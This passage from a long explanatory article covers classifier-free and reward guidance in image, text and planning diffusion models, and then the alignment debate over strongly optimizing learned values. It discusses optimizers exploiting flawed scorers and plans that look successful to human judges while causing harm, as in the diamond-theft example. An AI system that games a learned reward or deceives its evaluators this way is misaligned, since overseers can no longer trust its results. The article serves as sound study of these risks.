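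On one test set, DRM picked the preferred image 74.0% of the time when the images were clean, 73.0% at timestep 500 and 65.1% at timestep 750 (timestep 1,000 is pure noise). So it can compare images long before they are finished, though much less reliably at high noise. The pretrained weights improved accuracy on clean images, which at a lower resolution was 71.9% with them and 59.3% after the same amount of training from random weights.

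Zhang and colleagues used DRM to guide Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without gradients. At each of 50 steps, the sampler draws several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Candidates per step | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 | 0.650 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 16.84 | 9.02 | 0.661 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 16.81 | 9.32 | 0.663 | 7.8 |
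| 6 | 1.15 | 16.93 | 9.49 | 0.662 | 9.8 |

Held-out scores rose and diversity did not fall. But DRM's training data came from HPSv3's training dataset and parts of PickScore's and ImageReward's, so all three scorers may share DRM's biases, even though their networks differ.

DRM may be harder to exploit because it trains on noisy inputs like those that occur during sampling, its selection does not follow adversarial gradients, and every candidate is a step that the prior's sampler could have taken. But many small selections can still add up to a large departure from the prior. Choosing the best of n random candidates produces a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.96 nats for n = 6. Choosing among six finished images adds this divergence once, while choosing among six candidates at each of 50 steps can produce up to 48 nats.

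DRM is also built from the weights of Stable Diffusion, the generator it guides, so it may fail to penalize artefacts that Stable Diffusion often produces. Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not show whether DRM resists exploitation, because they did not optimize its score to the point of failure and compare the results with human ratings. A direct test would increase the number of candidates, or add DRM's gradient at rising strengths, and have people judge at each setting whether the images were still improving.

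## What strong guidance does to text

Strong guidance damages text as well as images. The output may repeat phrases, include odd words or become ungrammatical, even as its classifier score for the requested topic or tone keeps rising. The causes are similar, but most text samplers never revise a word after generating it.

### Ways to steer the next token

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, an early method that steers the language model GPT-2 by altering its memory of the text so far. For each token it has processed, GPT-2 stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to predict the next token. PPLM computes the gradient of an attribute's log-probability with respect to these numbers and shifts them slightly along it, usually 3 to 10 times per generated token. GPT-2 then predicts the next token from the altered memory.

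Dathathri and colleagues warn that, left unchecked, these updates quickly produce text that fools the attribute model. They therefore tie the result to the original model in two ways. One is a penalty on the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions. The other is to sample each token from a blend proportional to

p_altered^g × p_original^(1−g)

with g between 0.8 and 0.95. This has the same form as the CFG formula, but because g is below 1, it pulls predictions back towards the original model instead of extrapolating away from it.

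The experiments used word lists to control topic and a one-layer classifier to control sentiment. People judged whether each text had the requested attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. Some variants of the method generated several texts, discarded repetitive ones and kept the one the attribute model rated highest.

| Method | On topic | Fluency | Perplexity | Right sentiment | Fluency | Perplexity |
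|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11% | 3.60 | 39.9 | 19% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 16% | 3.68 | 38.4 | 42% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| PPLM | 47% | 3.39 | 43.6 | 40% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| PPLM, best of several | 52% | 3.52 | 44.0 | 74% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

PPLM greatly improved control of topic but slightly reduced fluency. For sentiment, choosing among unguided texts worked about as well as using PPLM's gradients alone and did not reduce fluency, though combining the two worked much better. The gradients lowered people's fluency rating for sentiment from 3.54 to 2.79, but perplexity hardly changed and so did not reflect this drop.

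Three methods from the following years change the token probabilities directly:

- FUDGE, by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein, trains a classifier on unfinished passages to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's output.
- GeDi, by Ben Krause and colleagues, uses a small language model that can write in either of two modes, one for the attribute and one for its opposite. Comparing the text's probability in the two modes gives a classifier by Bayes' rule.
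- DExperts, by Alisa Liu and colleagues, fine-tunes one small model on desirable text and another on undesirable text. It adds a multiple of the difference between their logits to the main model's logits.

CFG adds a similar difference in logits, but gets it by running a single model with and without the prompt.

### How a rare token takes over

For a single token, CFG at weight γ gives a probability proportional to

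p_u × (p_c/p_u)^γ

where p_c is the token's probability with the prompt and p_u its probability without it. Suppose there are three candidates. The prompt barely affects the first two but makes the third ten times as likely.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 0.60 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| With the prompt (γ = 1) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| γ = 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
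| γ = 3 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| γ = 4 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Each extra unit of γ multiplies the third token's weight by ten and leaves the others almost unchanged. At γ = 3, the model usually chooses a token that it would otherwise choose once in a hundred tries.

The third token might be a rare word that the prompt calls for, or it might be a mistake. Suppose its true probability without the prompt is also 0.01, but the model estimates it at 0.001. This error adds only about 0.014 nats to the average training loss at this position, so training does little to correct it. But guidance depends on the ratio of the probabilities with and without the prompt, and the error makes that ratio ten times too large.

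Some decoders therefore exclude implausible tokens before applying guidance. One rule keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability given the prompt. In the example, the cut-off is 0.06, which removes the third token and leaves the other two at 62% and 38% when γ = 4. DExperts makes a similar cut using the main model's probabilities. The cut has to come before guidance because guidance at γ = 4 makes the third token the most likely one, and it would then pass any such filter. The rule also removes rare words that would have been correct, and it does not limit guidance among the tokens that remain.

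### How one bad token spreads

A small risk at each token adds up over a passage. If every position had the three choices above, the third token would appear at least once in 47% of 64-token texts at γ = 1 and in 99.8% at γ = 2.

The model then has to continue from the mistake. Its predictions with and without the prompt now both depend on text unlike its training data, so both are less reliable, and guidance amplifies the difference between their errors. *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods that alter the final logits are prone to errors that cascade in this way.

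Strong guidance often makes text repetitive. Language models learn that a phrase is more likely to appear again each time it is repeated, and guidance can strengthen this effect if each copy also raises the guidance score. Suppose a phrase has a 20% chance of repeating immediately, and the classifier assigns the attribute twice the probability if it does. With guidance weight γ, the odds of another copy are then 0.25 × 2^γ. If these odds stay the same after each copy, the phrase repeats 0.25 times on average without guidance and 4 times at γ = 4. In practice, the model's own probability of a repeat also rises with each copy, so the repetition is less likely to end.

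### Scorers that have only read finished texts

A scorer trained only on complete texts can be inaccurate on the fragments it scores during generation, much as a scorer trained on clean images is inaccurate on noisy ones. For example, a review that begins "I expected to hate this film" is often positive, but a classifier trained on finished reviews may well rate those words as negative. Guidance towards positive reviews would then steer the model away from a good opening.

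The correct quantity at γ = 1 is the probability of the attribute averaged over all the ways the text might continue. FUDGE's classifier learns this directly because it trains on unfinished passages labeled with the attribute of the whole text, which makes it the counterpart of a noise-aware scorer. PPLM's sentiment classifier was instead trained on whole sentences, and Dathathri and colleagues applied it greedily, considering only the effect of the next token. They note that choosing the token with the best classifier score would reduce variety and could make the language degenerate. To reduce this risk, they gave the classifier a weighted average of the possible next tokens. That average is also an unfamiliar input to the classifier, like the blurry denoised estimates of an image model.

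### Overshoot with exact probabilities

Guidance can distort text even if all the model's probabilities are correct. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) proved this for *masked diffusion*, which starts with every position blank and gradually fills in the tokens in any order. They solved the guided process for texts of one and two tokens, assuming no errors from the network or the sampler.

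When only one token is generated, guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution. It moves probability away from tokens that the requested class shares with other classes. If the class shares no tokens, guidance has no effect at any weight. In images, guidance can distort even classes that never overlap.

With two tokens, the result generally differs from the tilted distribution. Suppose half of all texts are about food, split equally between "green salad" and "tomato soup", and the other half read "green paint". No complete text belongs to both classes, so the tilted distribution for food gives each dish 50% at every weight. But most texts that begin with "green" are about paint. At γ = 3, He and colleagues' formula gives "green salad" only 36%, and its share falls towards a third as γ grows.

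In the same example, a model that writes from left to right loses more variety than masked diffusion does. It has to choose between "green" and "tomato" first, and at γ = 3 it chooses "green" only 10% of the time. Masked diffusion sometimes starts with "salad", which no other class uses. Both samplers lose variety because they tilt the probabilities of individual words before the phrase is complete.

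He and colleagues also proved that a large weight makes the guided process change much more abruptly. In their 50-step simulations, the results no longer matched the theory at large weights. They suspect the steps were too coarse for such sudden changes, which would be another source of error in practice.

### Guidance weights on LLaDA

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, measured the effect of guidance weight on LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They used 13 tasks with 200 prompts each and applied a fixed rule to decide whether each text met the prompt's requirement. Every text had 64 tokens, generated in 64 steps. Their weight w corresponds to γ = 1 + w. The table shows the share of successful texts and the perplexity under GPT-2 for four tasks.

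| Task | Measure | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use three keywords | Success | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| | Perplexity | 43 | 32 | 37 | 45 | 124 |
| Use ten keywords | Success | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| | Perplexity | 40 | 32 | 37 | 51 | 128 |
| Match a length | Success | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| | Perplexity | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 1,364 |
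| Match a sentiment | Success | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| | Perplexity | 84 | 31 | 36 | 53 | 132 |

As with images, a little guidance improved text and a lot degraded it. Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity on seven tasks. In every task, it was lowest at γ = 1.5 and 3.6 to 11.2 times as high at γ = 5.

Success did not always fall with fluency. When the task was to avoid commas, success rose from 0.49 at γ = 1 to 0.89 at γ = 4.5. On one difficult task from the COLLIE benchmark, it peaked at 0.14 at γ = 2 and was zero from γ = 3.5 onwards.

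These averages combine prompts that respond very differently. Across all the tasks, 62% of prompts benefited from guidance, 23% succeeded without it, 9% did worse with it, 4% almost never succeeded, and the few others fitted none of these patterns. The shares were similar for Dream-7B, another diffusion language model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline at high weights to guidance overshooting on a growing share of prompts, not to a uniform loss across prompts.

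### Why low perplexity can be a bad sign

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so predictable text scores low. Repetitive text is very predictable. Suppose a text consists of one eight-token phrase repeated eight times. If the first copy has a perplexity of 40 and the model assigns each later token a probability of 95%, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.7.

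*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) steers a model by changing its internal activations instead of its logits, but strong steering causes damage similar to that from strong guidance. When the researchers steered several attributes at once with constant strength on LLaDA, perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.3 on average, while a language model's fluency rating fell from 3.56 to 2.20 out of 5. They explain that aggressive steering made the text repetitive. Perplexity and the fluency ratings agreed well on the three other models they tested.

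A simple baseline in Dathathri and colleagues' topic test showed a milder version of the problem. It directly raised the probabilities of words on the topic list. Its perplexity was 32, compared with 40 for plain GPT-2, but its texts used fewer distinct words.

The lowest perplexity is not necessarily the best, even when text is not repetitive. In *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*, raising γ from 1 to 3 lowered perplexity on web text from 22.9 to 14.7. Diversity rose slightly, so the text was not becoming more repetitive, but it was more predictable than the human-written originals, which had a perplexity of 17.2. This suggests comparing perplexity with that of real text instead of just minimizing it.

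The high perplexities on LLaDA at γ = 5 are therefore good evidence of damage. Those at γ = 1.5 are low, but this is weaker evidence of quality, and confirming the improvement would require a measure of repetition or human ratings.

### When guidance can stop

Zhou and colleagues also tested how long guidance has to stay on. They saved partly finished texts at seven points between 5% and 60% of the way through generation. From each point, they completed the text 24 times with guidance and 24 times without, keeping the prompt in both cases. The *commitment horizon* is the earliest point at which switching guidance off, then or at any later point, barely reduces the success rate.

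In their theory, guidance cannot help when the choice of next token does not affect the chance of success. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the model, continuing without guidance, succeeds 90% of the time after the first and 50% after the second. The overall chance of success is 70%, and guidance can raise it by favouring the first token. If both tokens lead to success 70% of the time, no reweighting can help. For a small excess weight w, the gain from one step is approximately w times the covariance between the guidance direction and the later chance of success. The gain is negative if guidance favours the worse token.

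For prompts with a measurable horizon, the horizon usually came early. The median on each task was between 16% and 42% of the way through generation. At the median horizon for the length task, the text was already very likely to meet the requirement, although 78% of the positions were still blank.

Switching off guidance at each prompt's horizon kept success within the planned margin of 3 percentage points on all 13 tasks. Success was 84% on the length task, compared with 82% under full guidance, and 71% on the sentiment task, compared with 67%. Late guidance can therefore be harmful as well as unnecessary. Switching off guidance also lowered perplexity on 11 of the 12 tasks where any prompt could switch.

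The result for all 13 tasks somewhat favors stopping guidance early, because prompts with no safe stopping point kept guidance throughout and were counted as having no loss. These made up 4% to 49% of the prompts on 12 tasks and all of the prompts on the other. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at prompts where guidance did stop early, they could not rule out a loss of more than 3 points on five tasks, though they could rule out a loss of more than 5.

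No single stopping time suits every prompt, either. Most of the variation in the horizon was between prompts for the same kind of task. *Steering Without Breaking* also found large differences between attributes and between models. In one small diffusion model, topic features reached half of their growth 2% of the way through generation, while sentiment features took until 23%. Dream formed its attributes mostly in the last quarter of generation. At equal control, steering mainly while each attribute was forming gave better text than constant steering in 82% of comparisons.

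These results seem to conflict with image guidance intervals, which leave out the earliest steps. But Zhou and colleagues mainly measured whether a text met its requirement, while the image experiments penalized lost variety. Early guidance could get texts to meet the requirement and still make them more alike.

A further experiment supports the idea that mistakes the sampler cannot undo are part of the problem. LLaDA's usual sampler never changes a token once it has written it. For 396 prompts on which generation had failed, Zhou and colleagues blanked out some of the written tokens and resumed guidance. When they blanked out three tokens at the earlier of two restart points, success rose from 23% to between 37% and 41%. How the tokens were chosen made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from being able to revise.

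### Guiding a plan instead of the tokens

Another approach applies guidance before the model generates any text. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-LDM, a model that is given a prompt and first uses diffusion to generate a *sentence embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the planned continuation. A decoder based on GPT-2 Large then generates the text from the prompt and the embedding.

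Attribute guidance acts only on the plan. A small classifier, trained on embeddings with different amounts of noise, supplies the gradient at each diffusion step. Later steps can correct small errors in the plan. The decoder still chooses words by their ordinary probabilities, so guidance cannot force a particular rare token into the text, although a badly distorted plan could still degrade the decoder's output.

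Lovelace and colleagues compared STAR-LDM with DExperts on 1,000 prompts each for sentiment and toxicity, generating ten continuations per prompt. Across a range of guidance strengths, STAR-LDM controlled the text better at a given perplexity and produced more varied three-word sequences. For positive sentiment, it scored above 0.95 at a guidance scale of 2 with little loss of fluency. Even at a scale of 5, which greatly reduced toxicity, its text stayed almost as varied as that of unguided GPT-2 Large.

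CFG towards the prompt also worked well on the plan. Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowered perplexity from 36.1 to 29.8, while diversity stayed at about 45. MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text, fell only from 94.6 to 94.0. These weights are mild, though, and γ = 2 is well below the level at which LLaDA's text deteriorated badly.

The comparison with DExperts does not isolate the benefit of guiding a plan. STAR-LDM also has extra network layers and further training on 16 billion tokens of web text, and a repetition penalty during decoding may hide some of the damage that guidance causes. A stricter test would guide the same trained model's plan in one run and its token probabilities in another, raising the strength until people judged that each method had failed.

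## What this degradation shows about optimizing learned values

An image model learns from photographs what faces look like, and an AI system could similarly learn which outcomes people value. Researchers disagree about whether optimizing such learned values would be safe, and image generators entered the argument in 2022. Both sides can cite the effects of guidance, because moderate guidance improves images even when the model is imperfect, while strong guidance ruins them.

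### The dispute over faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that human value is fragile. If a description of human values leaves out one component, a powerful system that follows the description could produce a future with almost no value. For example, a system whose values left out boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that models trained on many examples rarely make this kind of mistake. Faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but face generators do not leave out noses. Grace showed eight generated faces, not selected for quality, and reported that almost none on the same website were obviously deformed. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child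 drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A trained model is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and Grace doubted that slight errors in values would be disastrous. Grace made an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values it was trained on.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied on Twitter that a model may have learned what a face is, but the most face-like image it can find will not look human. Commenters on Grace's essay then disagreed about what "most face-like" means.

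One took it to mean the likeliest output of a face generator, and approximated this by replacing the generator's random input with zeros, which produced an ordinary face. Both that generator and the one behind Grace's examples were GANs. The trick is less reliable with diffusion models, where Pfrommer and colleagues found that setting the noise to exactly zero often gave images full of artefacts.

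Others took it to mean the image with the highest possible score from a face detector, and expected something grotesque. In the closest experiment, Shen and colleagues' bird test, gradients from an ordinary classifier produced meaningless patterns, while gradients from an attack-resistant classifier produced pictures resembling birds. Soares's prediction therefore looks right for ordinary scorers used alone, but less certain for attack-resistant ones.

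A further reply was that people generate images by using diffusion models to sample from a distribution, not by searching for the image with the highest rating. But this is strictly true only at γ = 1, and people usually prefer images made with a higher weight. The guidance weight sets where generation falls on a scale from sampling to maximizing the label probability.

### Two arguments

The pessimistic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

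- A learned scorer is accurate only near the data it was trained on.
- Strong optimization of its output leads far away from that data.
- So strongly optimizing learned values gives results that score highly but are not good.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay from 2024, argues that a function that judges actions correctly on almost all natural inputs is still unsafe for directing an enormous search, because the search can find unnatural inputs on which the function behaves very differently.

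The optimistic argument has the same structure:

- A prior keeps optimized samples near the data.
- Near the data, an imperfect scorer is accurate enough.
- So an imperfect scorer is good enough to optimize.

The two arguments can agree that scorers fail far from their data. They disagree about whether useful optimization has to go there.

### Which damage counts against the scorer

Damaged samples support the pessimistic argument only if the scorer caused the damage, and often something else did.

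| Cause of damage | What is at fault |
|---|---|
| Overshoot with exact models | The target or the sampler |
| Reward estimated from one sample | The sampler |
| Score errors far from the data | The prior |
| A correctly measured reward that omits something | The choice of reward |
| Adversarial gradients | The scorer |

In the example where guidance moved samples from a class centred at 2 to a mean of 15, every probability was correct. A value of 15 is more certain to belong to the class than a value of 2, although it is a very unusual member. A perfect face detector could also give its highest output to a caricature. An odd-looking "most face-like" image therefore does not prove that a model has learned the wrong idea of a face, and may only show that certainty about a label is a poor thing to maximize.

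The blueness reward is closer to Yudkowsky's original concern because it left out everything else the user wanted. But a person wrote that reward by hand, and Grace's argument is about values learned from examples.

Adversarial gradients are direct evidence of flaws in learned scorers. The bird experiment used no prior and no sampler, so the meaningless patterns must have come from the classifier. Human ratings are evidence of flaws in preference scorers too, because tuning a generator to raise its preference scores sometimes produced fewer images that people rated excellent.

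Better training might remove many of these errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but receive the wrong label. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought larger models, more data and *adversarial training* would probably remove them. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for small changes to inputs that cause the network to misclassify them, then trains the network to classify the changed inputs correctly.

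The essay describes two experiments that favour Christiano's view. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits in this way. Fooling it then required changes that a person would also find meaningful, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers of photographs the same way. Changes designed to fool these classifiers also altered what people reported seeing in a brief glimpse. The changes were less than a quarter as large as the typical difference between two photographs, and random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

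Adversarially trained classifiers still have weaknesses, and the method may not carry over to values. Adversarial training needs a rule for which changes the attacker may make, and correct labels for the results. With photographs, one can assume that a very small change leaves the label the same, but there is no comparable rule for plans, because changing one step can turn a good plan into a harmful one. A commenter on the essay added that adversarial examples may fool people too, in which case they would mislabel exactly the inputs that matter.

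### How strong is too strong

An example shows how an accurate scorer can help under moderate optimization and fail under strong optimization. Suppose outcomes differ in one feature x, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The true value of an outcome is x − 0.1x², which rises until x = 5 and then falls. The learned scorer outputs x. Its correlation with the true value is 0.99 across ordinary outcomes, so it would do very well in a test on ordinary data.

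Exact tilting with reward scale λ moves the mean of x to λ and leaves the variance at 1.

| λ | Average scorer output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 20 | −20.1 |

The true value rises until λ = 5, falls back to where it started at λ = 10 and then collapses, while the scorer's output keeps rising. Similarly, moderate guidance improves images before strong guidance damages them.

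The best outcomes in this example are far from the data. The prior would produce a value of 5 or more about once in 3.5 million samples. Reaching the best outcomes therefore requires leaving the data, which becomes a failure when the scorer's errors grow faster than the real benefits. Data from ordinary outcomes is not enough to locate that point.

The pessimistic conclusion also requires errors in a particular direction, since optimization would mostly avoid unusual outcomes if the scorer underrated them. But with many features, optimization moves furthest along whichever ones the scorer overrates. Suppose two independent features, each with variance 1, are both worth 1 per unit, and the scorer values them at 1.5 and 0.5. Tilting moves the features by 1.5λ and 0.5λ, for a true gain of 2λ. The scorer's output rises by 2.5λ, which overestimates the gain by 25% even though the scorer is right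 on average across the two features.

These examples suggest that the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete. One reviewer of the debate described fragility as a measure of sensitivity, which depends on the size and kind of the errors and on the process that acts on them. For example, a flawed scorer that is useful at λ = 3 can be disastrous at λ = 20.

### How well a prior holds

The optimistic argument relies on the prior to limit how far optimization goes. In the tilted distribution, however, the prior only penalizes unusual samples, and that penalty matters less as λ rises. A large enough λ outweighs the penalty on any image with nonzero prior probability, so the prior completely rules out only samples to which it gives zero probability.

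A trained prior is also least reliable far from its training data, where it is most needed. If the scorer learned from similar data, it is probably inaccurate in the same places, so the two catch fewer of each other's errors than independent models would.

Some methods give a firmer guarantee by limiting the optimization. Choosing the best of n samples from a prior cannot make any outcome more than n times as likely as it was under the prior, however wrong the scorer is. With 100 samples, a failure that the prior produces once in a million times can occur at most once in 10,000. Similarly, a *quantilizer* ranks the prior's possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

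Such limits help only if the prior rarely produces harmful actions. One commenter objected that a prior learned from human behaviour would include dangerous things that people might plausibly do, such as building an unsafe AI system. An optimistic commenter similarly argued that the image equivalent of a harmful plan is a realistic picture of a corpse when the user asked for a happy child, rather than a deformed face. A good prior makes outputs realistic, but only the scorer can distinguish which realistic plans are good.

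### Planning with a diffusion model

Researchers have applied guidance to plans as well as images. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes Diffuser, a diffusion model trained on records of simulated robots and other moving objects. Each sample is a *trajectory*, a table of the state and action at every moment of a plan. Diffuser generates all the moments together, starting from noise.

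The usual way to plan with a learned model is to train it to predict the result of each action, then run an ordinary planning algorithm on its predictions. Janner and colleagues observe that powerful planners exploit the model's errors, so the plans often look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories. They wanted to avoid this known problem.

Their alternative is to sample from the prior over trajectories multiplied by the exponential of the total reward. This is the tilted distribution with λ = 1. A second network, J, estimates the total reward of a noisy trajectory, which makes it a noise-aware scorer. At each denoising step, the sampler draws the next trajectory from a bell curve with mean

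μ + αΣ∇J(μ)

where μ is the prior's own mean for the step, Σ is the covariance of the step and α is the guidance strength. The sampler then resets the first state of the plan to the robot's actual state. Once the plan is finished, the robot carries out only the first action, and the process starts again. Replanning limits the harm from mistakes in the later parts of a plan, because the robot may never carry them out.

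Guidance worked well on a standard set of nine tests with simulated walking and running robots. The guided method, Diffuser, scored 77.5 on average, compared with 51.9 for a method that imitates the recorded actions and 78.9 for the best of the other methods. Its advantage over imitation varied widely between tests. In one with a hopping robot, Diffuser scored 93.6 and imitation 18.1, while in one with a running robot the scores were 42.8 and 42.6.

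These results support the optimistic argument at moderate guidance strengths, since the learned scorer helped the robot do better than imitation. J was trained on the same trajectories as the prior, so the two networks are probably weak in the same regions, but the results were still good.

Janner and colleagues also tried Diffuser as the prediction model inside conventional planners, including MPPI, which tests many random variations of a plan and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. The combination did no better than random actions. This fits the idea that sampling from a learned model is safer than optimizing against it. But MPPI also did badly in their maze tests, where it had a perfect model of the environment, so exploiting model errors may not be the main reason it failed with Diffuser.

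### When a plan becomes unrealistic

A commenter in the faces dispute reported that strengthening the scorer's influence in diffusion planning produces trajectories that have higher predicted value but are less realistic. Janner and colleagues' main experiments do not test this by raising α. One reason to expect it is that guidance can change the states in a plan directly, without finding actions that would lead to them.

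Suppose a cart starts at position 0 and can move up to 1 unit left or right, with every move equally common in the data. Its new position should equal its move. The learned prior wrongly allows small mismatches between the two, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is the new position, so further right is better.

| λ | Average move | Average impossible extra distance | Average planned position |
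|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

At λ = 10, most of the planned distance comes from a real move. Above that weight, the move can hardly increase, so stronger guidance mainly enlarges the impossible part of the distance. At λ = 100, the plan takes the cart almost twice as far as it can go.

The reward in this example is correct, so the unrealistic plan is evidence of an error in the prior, not evidence about whether the values are wrong. The failure is also mild, because the cart still moves as far right as it can. Plans that do not work can still be harmful, although an optimistic commenter expected overguided planners to typically fail in this mild way. For example, if there were a ditch between 0.95 and 1.5, the plan at λ = 100 would clear it, but the real cart would almost always land in it.

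Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, study why real diffusion planners produce infeasible plans. They identify inaccurate guidance during sampling as the primary cause, and derive a lower bound on the guidance error to show that plans can leave the *data manifold*, the region where realistic trajectories lie. They consider this a serious obstacle to using such planners where safety matters. Inaccurate guidance plays a larger role in their account than in the cart example, and their result shows that a prior does not guarantee realistic plans.

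### Bad images and bad plans

People are excellent at judging faces but much worse at judging plans. Ronny Fernandez stated this difference in a recorded conversation about Grace's essay with Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, after hearing Erdil's objections. A later comment credited the point to Erdil.

Fernandez's example was the task of keeping a diamond safe in a room. In many situations, the diamond appears to be there and a person would report success, although it is gone. A thief could have put a photograph in front of the camera, for instance. For a drawing of a face, however, looking like a face is almost the same as being a good drawing of one.

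This difference weakens the analogy at the training stage. A scorer trained on human judgements can at best learn what looks good to the people who judged. If they mistake some harmful plans for good ones, the scorer will rate such plans highly, even on inputs like its training data. A prior would not help, because such plans can be realistic. Preference scorers for images already have a mild form of this problem. They reward oversaturation because people like vivid colours.

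Erdil, crediting Christiano, also argued that the acceptable error rate depends on the stakes. If a face generator fails once in a million images, someone discards the image and the developers can correct the model. At the same error rate, a system that makes 10,000 important decisions a day would fail about once every 100 days, and a single failure could be catastrophic. Because good average performance does not limit the damage from the worst case, Erdil would not trust a face model's learned concept of a face as the target for an arbitrarily powerful optimizer, even if all its sampled faces looked right.

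Grace's defenders replied that the essay makes a narrower claim, that learned models do not leave out important parts of a complicated concept, and that success may not require a scorer that can withstand every attack. They also argued that recognition has proved easier than generation. Image classifiers exceeded human accuracy before image generators became realistic, so AI systems might learn to recognise bad plans before they can produce very capable ones.

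A third reply was that developers can keep retraining the scorer as the planner improves. This would correct the errors that people notice, but each round needs correct labels, so it would not fix the scorer's errors on plans that people misjudge.

### Turning down the weight

Users of image models deal with overguidance by lowering the weight. The same optimistic commenter compared setting the weight too high to building a good AI system and then deliberately crippling it. On this view, grotesque images at extreme weights are an expected result of a bad setting and not a cause for worry.

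This is a fair objection to treating γ = 20 as typical, but it assumes that someone can tell when the weight is too high. In the example with true value x − 0.1x², the scorer's output keeps rising as λ increases, so a person who relied on it would keep raising the weight. Even for images, the best weight depends heavily on which measure is used. People can choose a weight by looking at the images, but they often could not judge plans by inspecting them.

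Some plans do allow an independent check. An operator could run the cart's plan in a simulator or under supervision and compare the planned position with the one the cart reaches. The average gap is 0.1 at λ = 10 and 1 at λ = 100, and the larger gap would be a clear sign of too much guidance. This check works for consequences that someone can measure fairly soon, but it would not reveal a harm that appears years later or one that the measurement itself misses, as in the diamond example.

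There may also be pressure to keep the weight high. A higher setting might perform better most of the time and fail only rarely, so users would see many successes before they had a reason to lower it.

### Doing better than the data

A low guidance weight keeps samples typical of the data, but typical is sometimes not good enough. One pessimistic commenter argued that this is the main drawback of relying on a prior. Someone who wants an excellent essay does not want the most probable one, which might be a single word. A good picture of a face is also a typical one, so faces are an easy case. A plan for a much better future would probably look unusual by present standards, so a strong prior might rule it out.

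The commenter predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces could not produce good faces under classifier guidance. Cywiński and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small scale. When they guided their fish model towards unfamiliar objects, it produced only fish with added features. At that guidance strength, the prior kept the images realistic but also prevented the sampler from producing the requested object.

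Developers could extend the prior by retraining it on its own best samples, and an optimistic commenter expected planners to learn new behaviour in roughly this way. Choosing the best of n samples makes any outcome at most n times as likely, but this limit grows with each round of retraining. If each round keeps the best of six samples and retrains the prior on the results, an outcome can become up to six times as likely per round. After ten rounds the limit is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, so it no longer rules out that a failure that began at one in a million becomes common.

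Diffuser shows that a planner can also produce new behaviour without retraining. Janner and colleagues trained it only on straight-line trajectories, and it generated V-shaped ones by joining two lines where they crossed. For maze tests, they trained it on journeys between random locations. With the start and goal fixed, it filled in the route between them and scored 119.5 on average, compared with 100 for a reference expert and 47.0 for the best competing method. These tests did not use a reward gradient, so the new behaviour came from the prior.

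This works because each denoising step compares only nearby moments of the plan, so every short segment has to resemble the data but the plan as a whole can be new. This supports the optimistic argument, since a planner can build plans better than those in its data from familiar parts. But it also makes the prior less protective, because a harmful plan can consist entirely of ordinary steps.
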